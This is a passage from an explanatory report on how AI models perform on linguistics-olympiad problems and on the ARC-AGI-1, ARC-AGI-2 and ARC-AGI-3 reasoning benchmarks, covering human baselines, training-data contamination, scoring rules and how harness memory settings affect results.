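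The prompts partly explain this contrast. A student writes one explanation for each problem and can go back and correct it. The models received each task in a separate prompt, which included the full data and asked for a new explanation. A student who had to explain the same language four times without seeing the earlier attempts might also be inconsistent. The contradiction does show that Gemini's first analysis was unreliable, because the prompt contained the data needed for the right one. But Gemini might not have kept two incompatible theories if it had worked on the whole problem at once.

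Some of the jury's other complaints are also partly about the conventions for writing solutions. The models wrote too much and often gave an example sentence where the jury wanted the rule. For Iquito, they might show one verb in the past tense and one in the future instead of naming the two suffixes. The olympiad tells students not to write out their train of thought, and students can see from past solutions what earns marks. The models were told to give a summary with tables or diagrams and to avoid long narration, but they weren't told how the jury awards marks.

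The prompts are harder to blame for missed or overcomplicated rules. In Komnzo, sentences set in the non-recent past contain a separate element *-a-*, which some students identified but none of the five AI systems did. Gemini also analysed the Komnzo verb "call" wrongly. The forms *nznästh* and *zwäsath* both contain the stem *-s-*, but Gemini gave the stem as *-näs-*. To explain why *-näs-* doesn't occur in the second form, Gemini added a rule that *n* disappears after *w*. The extra rule fits the data, just as an exception for one noun would have fitted the invented plurals at the start, but it is unnecessary if the stem is *-s-*.

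Sánchez and colleagues suggest that models may struggle to generalise from sparse data. They may be right, but two errors on the Komnzo problem are weak evidence, especially as Claude still earned 16 of the problem's 20 points. The jury's remarks are better read as describing where strong models lost marks than as measuring how often they fail to generalise.

The weaker systems made more basic errors. Some invented words or sounds that weren't in the data. The competition winner wrote that the verb in Iquito "typically" comes after the subject, although it always does in the problem. In its explanation of Komnzo, it treated *th* as a suffix of *thafa*, a word that begins with *th*.

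Students and models tended to lose marks on the same items. For every item in the grading schemes, the researchers compared the percentage of students who earned the mark with the percentage of AI systems that did. The rank correlation was 0.57, where 1 would mean the same order of difficulty and 0 would mean no relation. However, the Komnzo problem was relatively easy for the models, and the Iquito problem was relatively easy for the students.

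The figure for the models is crude, however, because with only five systems, the percentage that earned a mark can take six values, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20. Two of the systems earned almost nothing, so most of the variation comes from the other three. The moderate correlation suggests that some rules are harder for any solver to find, but it doesn't show that students and models find them in the same way.

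### Could the models have known the languages?

Secrecy ruled out memorised answers but not knowledge of the languages, and Sánchez and colleagues looked for signs of such knowledge in three ways.

First, they checked how much material on each language is available online. Yup'ik appears most in public web sources. The labelled web text mentioned earlier is in Yup'ik and Yélî Dnye, with less than one megabyte for each. Glottolog, a catalogue of the world's languages, lists around 50 to 60 works each on Yup'ik and Iquito. If such material had decided the results, the models should have done well on both Yup'ik and Yélî Dnye. Claude scored 18.5 points for Yup'ik, but its lowest score, 10.5, was for Yélî Dnye and its highest, 19, was for Sakurabiat.

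This is weak evidence either way. Each language appears in only one problem, so there is no way to separate how well a model knew the language from how hard the problem was. The Yélî Dnye problem might have been even harder for a model that had never seen the language.

One of the 2024 IOL problems that Kocmi and colleagues used was also about Komnzo, and both the problem and its solution had been public for two years. The 2026 questions were new to models and students, but a model trained on the 2024 problem and solution could already have picked up some of the grammar, and so could a student who had practised on past problems.

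The second check was a quiz in which nine models answered 33 multiple-choice questions about the languages, such as where people speak them, and 40 on picking out a real word. Each question had four options, so guessing would give 25%. The models scored between 73% and 94% on the factual questions and between 37.5% and 75% on the word questions. They had clearly learned some facts about the languages, but the word scores are harder to interpret because some of the wrong options were scrambled words. A model can reject *aknaepvn* as a Yup'ik word because it looks odd, even if it has learned no Yup'ik.

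The best puzzle solver did rather badly in the quiz:

| Model | Facts about the languages | Recognising words | Automatic score on the problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 93.9% | 72.5% | 45.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.9% | 75.0% | 52.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.9% | 67.5% | 41.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 52.5% | 75.1 |
| Command A+ | 72.7% | 37.5% | 19.4 |

Claude came seventh of the nine on the average of the two sets. Its lead on the problems is therefore hard to explain by greater knowledge of the languages, at least of the kind the quiz measured.

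Across all nine models, the correlation between quiz results and scores on the problems was 0.38. With so few models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8, so there may be no relation or a strong one. Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that the knowledge helped, because a generally better model might do well at both.

For the third check, the researchers removed each language's name and all background information from the problems. They gave the original and anonymous versions to seven models, three times each. The table gives the change in the automatic score, with 95% confidence intervals:

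| Model | Change without name and background | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Max | −11.7 | −23.3 to +0.6 |
| Command A+ | −5.9 | −18.0 to +3.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −5.6 | −16.2 to +3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −3.0 | −15.2 to +10.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | −0.7 | −16.9 to +12.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | +1.2 | −19.8 to +18.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +7.4 | −11.0 to +28.2 |

No single model's change is statistically significant, but the intervals are wide enough to include sizeable effects. Claude, for example, could have lost 15 points without the background. For comparison, Claude scored 9.5 points above the gold line on the jury's scale, though the two scales differ.

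Averaged over the models, only Yélî Dnye showed a significant drop, of 5.8 points. *Dnye* means "language", so the language's name is a clue to the phrase *nkéli dnye*, "English language". Removing the name removes a clue that anyone reading the original problem could use, so the drop can be explained without assuming that the models relied on outside knowledge.

This check also leaves the words themselves unchanged, so however many problems it covered, a model that knows some Yup'ik might still recognise the language. Respelling the 2026 problems, as in the UK puzzles that Garnham and Shareghi used, would hide the words as well, making it a stronger test of whether the models had relied on knowing the languages. But it would again be hard to separate the effect of losing that knowledge from the effect of strange spelling.

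None of the three checks measures what a model knows about languages in general. Some open models show their reasoning, and on the Sakurabiat problem they referred to kinship systems in the wider Tupian family. On the Yélî Dnye problem, they tried ideas from Papuan and Austronesian languages, even though they were told in the problem that the language has no known relatives. Claude and Gemini explained Yup'ik using terms such as "iambic feet", a pattern of weak and strong syllables. The olympiad expects students to manage with school vocabulary such as "suffix" and "consonant".

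This is knowledge of rules from training, rather than knowledge of one language. The medal-level scores show that the best models can combine that knowledge with a page of new data to work out most of a grammar. Problems based on real languages can't easily test how well the models would do if the rules were unlike those of any language they had read about.

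## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2: grid puzzles with two or three worked examples

### A task about shapes with holes

A puzzle about a real language always leaves some doubt about what the solver already knew. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1, a test that contains no language. In each puzzle, a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another.

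Here is a small invented task in the same format. People see the grid as coloured squares, but language models usually receive it as digits. In the standard code, 0 is black, 2 is red, 3 is green and 5 is grey.

```
          Example 1       Example 2         Test

Input     5 5 5 0 0 0     5 5 5 0 5 5 5     5 5 0 5 5 5 5
          5 0 5 0 5 5     5 5 5 0 5 0 5     5 5 0 5 0 0 5
          5 5 5 0 5 5     5 5 5 0 5 5 5     0 0 0 5 5 5 5
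                          5 5 5 0 0 0 0

Output    3 3 3 0 0 0     2 2 2 0 3 3 3     ?
          3 0 3 0 2 2     2 2 2 0 3 0 3
          3 3 3 0 2 2     2 2 2 0 3 3 3
                          2 2 2 0 0 0 0
```

In the first example, the shape on the left turns green and the one on the right turns red. The left shape is also larger, so the rule might depend on position or size. The second example rules out both ideas, because the larger shape is again on the left but turns red. Both green shapes have a hole. In the test grid, the shape on the right has a hole, so it turns green and the solid square turns red.

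Both examples also fit a rule that turns shapes made of eight cells green and all others red. The ring in the test grid has ten cells, so it would turn red. Few people would consider this rule. As with the invented plurals, the examples can't exclude every alternative, and the test relies on the assumption that people share a preference for simple rules about objects.

Real tasks usually have two to five examples, with grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and up to ten colours. The solver has two attempts to choose the size of the output grid and get every cell right. Guessing has almost no chance of working, because even a solver who knew that the answer above had 21 cells in three colours would have more than ten billion grids to choose from.

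### What Chollet wanted to measure

Chollet defined intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not by how skilled it already is. A program that has practised on millions of games may beat every person at chess and still be a slow learner. To compare learners, a test therefore has to limit how much their earlier knowledge and practice can help.

ARC tasks assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, which includes the idea of an object, counting, and simple geometry such as symmetry or being inside something. Children have this knowledge before about age four, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). Each task has its own rule, so that nobody can prepare for a particular task. Chollet tried to remove the benefit of prior knowledge and keep training coverage low, in the terms used for the language puzzles.

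The score counts correct grids but doesn't measure efficiency, so a system trained on many similar puzzles gets the same credit as a person who has never seen one.

ARC-AGI-1 could also be partly solved by brute force. In the first contest, in 2020, the best entry solved 20% of the secret tasks, and the entries together solved 49%. Most of the successful entries tried huge numbers of combinations of simple grid operations until one fitted the examples. The ARC Prize Foundation, which has run the contests since 2024, therefore released a harder version in 2025, which Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) describe in *ARC-AGI-2*.

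ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but combines several rules in each task. In one task, coloured rectangles with holes serve as a key, and every other shape takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. In another, the solver stacks shapes at one side of the grid, and the colour of their outlines determines which side. In a third, the solver cuts out a framed area, resizes some objects and fits them into holes of the same shape.

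### What the human figures count

Several human figures are in circulation for the two tests, and they measure different things:

| Figure | Tasks | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 97% and 98% | ARC-AGI-1, private | Scores of two individual testers |
| 76% | ARC-AGI-1, public training | Average of online workers |
| 64% | ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation | Average of online workers |
| 99% | ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation | Tasks that at least one of ten workers solved |
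| 100% | ARC-AGI-2 | Tasks that at least two people solved |

The two testers together solved every private task of ARC-AGI-1. Little is known about them, but they were probably better than most people at such puzzles. The averages and the 99% figure come from a study of 1,729 online workers by Solim LeGris and colleagues at New York University. The 99% figure is for groups of ten, not a typical person.

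The 100% for ARC-AGI-2 is also a group figure, and it follows from how the Foundation chose the tasks. Chollet and colleagues kept a task only if at least two people had solved at least one of its test grids in their first two tries. About a third of the candidate tasks had more than one. Some very hard tasks will have passed by luck. If only one person in nine can solve a task and nine people try it, there is a 26% chance that at least two succeed.

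To select the tasks, the Foundation tested 407 people in a conference room between November 2024 and May 2025. They made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids, and 62% of the attempts succeeded, usually in two or three minutes. Occupation, mathematical background and experience with puzzles had no clear relation to success. On the selected tasks, Chollet and colleagues report that people solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, or 75% when averaged by task.

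These averages may understate what people can do. The study counted looking at a task for more than five seconds as an attempt. In a 90-minute session, participants received $5 for each task they solved, on top of a fee of $115 to $150, so someone who wanted to earn as much as possible would have skipped the hard tasks.

### Was the average 53%?

The technical paper gives no average success rate for the 120 semi-private tasks alone, which matter most for a comparison because they are the secret tasks on which ARC Prize tests commercial models. An online post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, offers an estimate. According to a chart in the paper, an average of about 4.8 people solved each of these tasks. ARC Prize's announcement of the test put the number who tried each task at about nine or ten. The average success rate was 53% if nine people tried each task, or 48% if ten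 did.

The least certain part of this estimate is the number of people who tried. The paper's totals give only 7.3 attempts per test grid (13,405/1,848), but about 9.8 per task, because many tasks had several test grids. The announcement's "nine or ten" may therefore count someone twice if they tried both grids of a task. If the chart shows how many people solved each test grid, 7.3 is a better divisor, and the average success rate is 66%.

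That figure assumes the semi-private tasks had a typical number of testers, but the Foundation may have shown the tasks it kept to more people than the ones it dropped. The paper therefore supports a range of about 48% to 66% better than "53% or lower". ARC Prize's website gives 60%, though it isn't clear for which tasks. The Foundation has released its human-testing data, which should allow an exact count.

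By any of these figures, the average person scores far below 100%, and apparently no individual has solved all the semi-private tasks. The post suggests that many tasks may need a lucky idea that doesn't come to everyone, or that some may have more than one reasonable answer, so that even an ideal solver would lose points. Such ambiguity may affect a few tasks but not many, because the best AI systems now score above 90% on secret tasks of matched difficulty. Where a task is ambiguous, the second attempt gives solvers some protection.

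### From 3% to 91% in nineteen months

On ARC-AGI-1, the best score rose only from 20% in 2020 to about 34% in early 2024, while developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold. Entries that adapted to each task during the test reached about 55% in the 2024 contest. That December, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% at an estimated cost of $200 per task, and 88% at $20,000 per task. Both scores are above the online workers' 64% and below the two testers' scores, though each group solved a different set of tasks. The o3 that OpenAI later released scored 53% at its medium setting.

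ARC-AGI-2 started the climb again from almost nothing:

| Date | System | Score | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3, medium setting | 3.0% | Semi-private |
| November 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | 24.0% | Private |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | Semi-private |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2, highest setting | 52.9% | Semi-private |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54% | Semi-private |
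| Early 2026 | Gemini Deep Think | 85% | Semi-private |
| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen, contest winner | 91.25% | Private |

Chollet and colleagues treat scores below 5% as noise, so no model had made meaningful progress by May 2025. People's average success rates on the semi-private and private tasks were within one percentage point of each other, so scores on the two sets are roughly comparable.

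When models overtook the average person depends on the divisor used to calculate the average person's score. GPT-5.2 and Poetiq's system reached the low end of the range of possible averages in December 2025, but not 66%. Gemini Deep Think's 85% is above the whole range. Nobody has published an individual's score on the full set, so we don't know whether 85% is also above the level of a skilled puzzle solver.

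Poetiq's harness, the software it built around the model, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and the cost per task from $0.81 to $31, according to ARC Prize (2025). The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that Poetiq's system scored 75% on the public tasks with GPT-5.2.

The contest entries ran under tighter limits. They had no internet access, so they couldn't call a proprietary model, and they had twelve hours on four modest graphics processors for 240 tasks. That averages three minutes per task, not much more than people took. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the Foundation had already decided that 2026 would be the last year for ARC-AGI-2, and that the grand prize would go to the best team whatever its score.

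The Foundation released the results on 4 December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85%, the mark that nobody had reached in 2025, so the guarantee wasn't needed. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs came second. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that Chen's system achieved this score on hidden tasks.

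### How a top-ranked system works

One of the highest-ranked entries uses a version of the propose, test and revise loop described earlier for list functions. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026), Frieder describes a group of agents that run on the same open language model in separate workspaces. Each agent writes and tests programs that turn a task's input grids into output grids. Another component, the refiner, inspects the agents' solutions and revises the proposed answers.

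On the task about holes, an agent might first write a program that turns the largest shape green and the rest red. The program reproduces the first example but paints the solid block green in the second. After comparing that result with the correct grid, the agent might try a program that turns a shape green if it surrounds an empty cell on all four sides. This program reproduces both examples.

The program still fails the test because the hole in the longer ring is two cells wide. Each empty cell has another empty cell beside it, so the program paints the ring red. The examples contained only one-cell holes, so they couldn't reveal the mistake. Another agent may have written a better program, or the refiner may notice that a shape with an obvious hole has the wrong colour.

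Frieder's system scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. Its model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, has 176 billion parameters and would not normally fit on the contest's hardware, so the system uses a compressed version with some components removed and others stored at low precision. One of the selected versions also had extra reinforcement learning. Frieder attributes the score to the combination of many such choices rather than any single one. The score therefore reflects a carefully engineered system and is weak evidence of how the same model would perform with a plain prompt.

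Other entries don't write programs. NVIDIA's entry, NVARC, won the 2025 contest with a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model that kept training during the test on each new task's examples. This training changes the model's weights, so it isn't in-context learning. CompressARC, which won a 2025 prize for its paper, has no training before the test. For each puzzle, it starts with a tiny network of 76,000 random weights and trains it on that puzzle alone. It solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation tasks and 4% of ARC-AGI-2's.

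*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program with no neural network that searches for short rules that reproduce the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, using about 30 seconds of ordinary computing per task. The designers of ARC-AGI-2 meant it to resist brute force, and it mostly does, but the first 13 points of a score are weak evidence of anything like human reasoning.

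### The colour code

In late 2025, ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think with a prompt that contained grids of digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. In its reasoning, the model nevertheless wrote "Target is Green (3)" and called 6 magenta, both of which match ARC's colour code.

The model could hardly have guessed this, so its training data must have included a good deal of ARC material. That isn't surprising, because the public tasks and many people's solutions have been online for years. ARC Prize describes this as a new kind of overfitting, in which a model learns so much from public tasks that it does well on similar private ones it hasn't seen. ARC Prize couldn't tell whether developers had done this on purpose, or how much it had helped.

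Models probably benefit more from seeing the kinds of rule in the public tasks than from knowing that 3 is green, which doesn't solve any task. A model that has seen hundreds of puzzles about holes, symmetry and falling blocks starts the next one with a good prior, like a student who has worked through past olympiads. The people in the Foundation's study had only a short tutorial. The models did solve new tasks, but their high scores are poor evidence of efficient learning in Chollet's sense.

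Keeping tasks secret also gives only limited protection. Four contests between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 private ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Entrants received about 10,000 scores on these tasks in all, from which they could slowly learn what worked. Chen scored 91.25% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2, which, unlike the semi-private ones, have not passed through commercial developers' servers, so a leak is a less likely explanation for that score than for the others.

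*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports a preliminary test of how much models depend on the familiar format. The test replaced each digit with a symbol, such as an exclamation mark for 0 and a question mark for 1, but left the tasks otherwise unchanged. GPT-5.2 scored substantially lower with the symbols on the public evaluation sets of both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, in each of two runs.

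They conclude that the model had overfitted to the digits. This is plausible, especially because GPT-4 had done almost as well with symbols as with digits in Lewis and Mitchell's smaller matrices. But rows of punctuation, like respelled languages, may simply be harder for a model to read, for example if software merges neighbouring symbols into one token. The trial used only one set of symbols, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

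### Do models find the rule that the designers had in mind?

A model can produce the right grid using a rule that only happens to work for that puzzle. Suppose the row 3 3 8 5 5 becomes 8 and the row 1 4 7 becomes 4, where each number stands for a colour. Most people would say the rule is to pick the middle number. But another rule also fits, which is to pick the number that occurs least often or, if several are tied, the second smallest of those. Both rules give 5 for the test row 2 5 6, but for 6 2 9 the first gives 2 and the second gives 6.

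Claude Sonnet 4 gave essentially the second rule for a task of this kind, and its answer was correct. Beger and colleagues found this example while checking the rules that models and people stated for ConceptARC, a set of ARC-style tasks from 2023. ConceptARC has ten puzzles for each of 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below", and each puzzle has three test grids, for a total of 480 items. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) had earlier found a large gap between people and GPT-4 on these tasks.

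By 2025 the gap in accuracy had closed for the best model. Beger and colleagues asked three reasoning models for both a grid and a rule, and compared the rules with the ones the designers had intended. They classified each as intended, as unintended but consistent with the examples, or as wrong. The models in this table read the grids as digits and could run Python code:

| Solver | Correct grids | Share of these with an unintended or wrong rule |
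|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73.0% | about 7% |

The models' rules also mentioned cells, rows and numbers more often than people's did, and objects and shapes less often. In one task, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was instead to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number and remove the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer for the test grid.

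The human figure of 7% is uncertain because participants gave no rule, or one too unclear to classify, for about 19% of their correct grids. If they had used an unintended rule for all of those grids, the human share would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. That's an extreme assumption, since people who describe a puzzle vaguely usually haven't found an elaborate numerical shortcut. The difference between people and o3 is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

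A model's stated rule might also differ from whatever produced its answer, but Beger and colleagues found that the output grid followed the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they examined. The rules varied between runs, however. When the researchers gave each model the same 48 items three times, its rule was classified the same way all three times for only a little more than half of the items.

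The comparison is also open to objection because people saw coloured pictures, while the models saw digits, which have an order that colours lack. People given digits might have used numerical shortcuts too. Beger and colleagues reply that nobody has tested this and that their argument doesn't depend on it. Others had taken high scores on the digit version as proof of humanlike abstraction, and the rules the models stated show that high scores don't prove it.

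That reply is fair, but it limits what we can conclude. The unintended rules were mostly valid inferences from what the models could see, and "correct" here means the rule the designers intended. The models had different expectations from people about which rules are likely, which matters when a rule has to apply to new cases, such as the row 6 2 9.

Accuracy could also understate how well the models found rules when they received pictures instead of digits. Even with Python, o3 produced the correct grid for only 29.2% of the items, but it stated an intended rule for 40.0%. For Gemini, the figures were 5.8% and 23.5%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so they could find a rule without drawing the correct grid. All three models date from the first half of 2025, and the percentages may be quite different for the frontier models of late 2026.

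### One right answer out of ten, or all ten

Testing a rule on many grids shows more directly whether it is partly wrong. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new tasks for the same 16 concepts. Each task has three examples and ten test grids. The study tested only open models, and the best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right.

The model solved at least one of the ten grids for 93.2% of the tasks, but all ten for only 23.2%. If it had either fully understood each task or not understood it at all, it would have solved all ten grids for 63.5% of the tasks and none for the rest. If its errors had been independent and equally likely on every grid, it would have solved all ten for about 1%. For many tasks, the model seems to have had a rule that worked on some grids but not others, or to have had the right rule but applied it unreliably.

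The researchers reviewed every task by hand to make sure three examples were enough to find the rule. They also found that for 68.9% of the tasks, at least one model had solved each of the ten grids, so impossible tasks can't account for most of the failures. No people attempted the new tasks, so it isn't clear how consistent a person would be. People also make slips when they fill in large grids.

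Qwen3.5-27B did well when the rule depended on position and badly when it required comparing or counting. It scored 83% on tasks about the centre of something, but 40% on ordering, 36% on "same or different" and 33% on counting. Counting is part of the core knowledge that people or models taking ARC are expected to have. But the new tasks show counts as coloured bars laid over the original grid, and working out this format may be harder than the counting itself.

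The models averaged 54.4% on the old ConceptARC tasks and 31.2% on the new ones. The old tasks have been public since 2023, so contamination could explain some of the difference. The new tasks may also be harder, and without human scores on them there is no good way to tell how much each factor contributes.

Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network from scratch on the examples alone. With three examples per task, it solved all ten test grids for 2% of the tasks. With 24 examples, it did so for 58.3%, well above the best language model's score. The main obstacle, at least for this network, was the small number of examples rather than an inability to represent the rules. Qwen3.5-27B's broad training let it do much better with three examples.

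They then looked for signs of shared abstractions inside Qwen3.5-27B. Tasks that called for the same action, such as recolouring or moving an object, produced more similar internal activity than tasks with different actions. In the middle layers, a task's activity was closer to that of a task with the same action than to that of a task with a different action 73.4% of the time (chance is 50%). When they compared only tasks whose grids looked alike, the figure fell only to 71.6%, so visual similarity explains little of the effect. Unlike Yang and colleagues' work on abstract variables, this experiment did not alter the activity to see whether the answers changed, so it does not show that the model used this grouping to solve the tasks.

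All these tasks give the solver all the information at the start. Critics of ARC-AGI-1 have objected to this since the o3 preview. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a test with complete examples and a single correct answer covers a narrow kind of problem, because the solver never has to explore. Chollet had also written that the test was "not an acid test for AGI" (artificial general intelligence). In ARC-AGI-3, the solver has to act to find out the rules.

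## ARC-AGI-3: finding the rules of a game by playing it

### A game without instructions

A player of ARC-AGI-3 sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. The player knows which of these the game accepts, but not what they do or how to win. Each action produces a new picture of the grid, called a frame, or a short animation. Nothing moves until the player acts again, so quick reflexes don't help.

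Suppose a game shows a blue square, some grey blocks and an orange ring. The player presses the first key, and the square moves one cell to the right, towards the ring. The key might mean "move right" or "move towards the ring". The player can find out which by pressing it when the square is to the right of the ring, because from the left both rules predict the same move. The player also has to find out whether the ring is the goal, a trap or decoration.

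In ARC-AGI-3, the player chooses the examples, which the designer did in the earlier tests, and each example uses an action. A good player therefore needs to notice which rules are still possible and pick actions that distinguish between them, as the program learner that selected its own examples did.

The ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. Of its 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and 55 are fully private. According to the Foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, the designers assumed only core knowledge, including simple physics and the idea that some objects pursue goals. They avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They tried to make the games unlike existing video games and unlike one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs.

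The first level of each game is an easy tutorial. Later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. A player who acts at random should finish a later level less than once in 10,000 tries.

### How actions become a score

The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline. If the baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model finishes in *a* actions, then

level score = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

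A model that takes 20 actions on a level with a baseline of 10 scores (10/20)² = 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. Squaring the ratio heavily penalizes trial and error. The limit of 1.15 keeps one lucky shortcut from dominating a game's score. As printed, the formula allows up to 132% for a level, although the paper elsewhere gives the maximum as 115%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second 2, and so on, for a total of 15. A game's score is the weighted average of its level scores, but it can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. A model that takes twice the baseline number of actions on each of the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25/15 = 10%. If it had matched the baseline on those three levels, it would have scored 40%. The overall score is the average over all games.

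ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions taken in the game, so a model can reason for an hour or run a thousand simulations between two key presses without penalty.

To limit costs, ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times the baseline on a level. The designers consider the effect negligible, because such a slow solution would earn at most 4% for that level. But levels come in a fixed order, so the model also misses all the later ones, which it might have played well once it understood the game.

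### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize tested close to 500 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco (it has reported both 458 and 486). Participants didn't need any experience with puzzles. In a 90-minute session, each person tried about nine games, with one attempt and roughly 20 minutes for each. ARC Prize paid them $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game they finished. At least ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

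At the launch, ARC Prize summed up the results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." As with ARC-AGI-2, the human figure results from how ARC Prize chose the games and is not an average of people's scores.

The average human result is much lower. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* (April 2026) lists the results for the 25 public games. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of fourteen finished bp35. Across all 25 games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses the same recordings to estimate that the average tester would have scored 48%. The private games are harder, so the average on those is probably even lower.

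The baseline has also changed. At launch, it was the second-lowest number of actions anyone had needed to complete a level. This depended too much on luck, because in at least one game an early choice made without enough information could rule out the shortest solution. In April, ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median among people who had completed the level. It also raised the limit on a level's score from 100% to 115%, so that one slow level wouldn't ruin the score for an otherwise excellent game. The two changes raised scores by about half a percentage point in total.

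The median leaves out everyone who got stuck. Only two people finished the last level of bp35, so its baseline is the slower person's result. A model that matches the baseline on every level is therefore doing much better than the typical tester, since many testers never reached the last levels. A model can score 100% without matching the baseline everywhere, because faster levels can make up for a slightly slow one.

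### Three kinds of error

The four models that ARC Prize lists for the launch scored between 0.1% and 0.5% on the semi-private games, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. In May, two newer models did no better, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18%.

To find out why, ARC Prize reviewed 160 of these two models' runs on the public games. Its staff wrote a winning strategy for each game, used AI coding agents to compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three kinds of error.

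The most common mistake was to notice what an action did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to copy a picture by turning a container and dipping it in paint. By its sixth action, Opus had seen that one key turned the container and another poured paint. It never worked out that it had to use the two together to copy the picture, and it scored zero.

The models also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 took ls20, a game about combining keys, for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes GPT-5.5's guess that "the central object might be the ball". As with the riddles that had lost their trick, the resemblance to something familiar misled the models, and they used their actions to test the wrong kind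 of rule.

The third error was to win a level with a false idea of the rules. Opus finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough that the mistake didn't matter, but the second level required pushing objects and matching shapes. Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered. Its false rule had fitted everything it saw in the first level, just as the living-things rule fitted all four invented plurals.

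Opus tended to stick to a wrong theory, whereas GPT-5.5 had trouble settling on any theory. In ar25, a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

The analysis gives examples of errors but not how often each one occurred, so it can't show how much each contributed to the low scores. The standard test didn't return GPT-5.5's reasoning, so that reasoning came from a special mode that prompted the model to describe its thinking. In July, OpenAI argued that the test itself was making its models forgetful.

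### What a model is allowed to remember

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. The company found this surprisingly low for a model that had finished commercial video games, and it looked at what information the official harness kept between actions.

The harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its earlier moves and the short notes that went with them, but it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only about 42 frames fit. On longer levels, Sol could no longer see how it had learned the controls.

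OpenAI switched on two features that its own products use. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, compaction, replaces a long conversation with a summary instead of cutting off its beginning. With both on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

If OpenAI is right, the lost reasoning may also account for some of GPT-5.5's behaviour in May, since a model that can't remember rejecting Frogger as an explanation is likely to propose it again. Lost reasoning explains Opus's errors less well, because Opus held on to its theories too firmly.

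ARC Prize chose a bare setup because it wants to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and because it thinks a generally intelligent system should be able to decide for itself what to write down. It had also seen that designers can build their own knowledge into a harness. Researchers at Duke University built one while working with three of the public games. On a variant of another game, tr87, the harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on bp35 the score was 0% with or without it. A harness like this can contain a good strategy for some games without making the model better at finding one.

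This argument is strong against harnesses made for the test, but it hardly applies to a general feature that keeps a model's own reasoning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet accepted this distinction, saying that custom-made harnesses were off limits but that general settings available to every customer were fair if the tester reported them and their cost.

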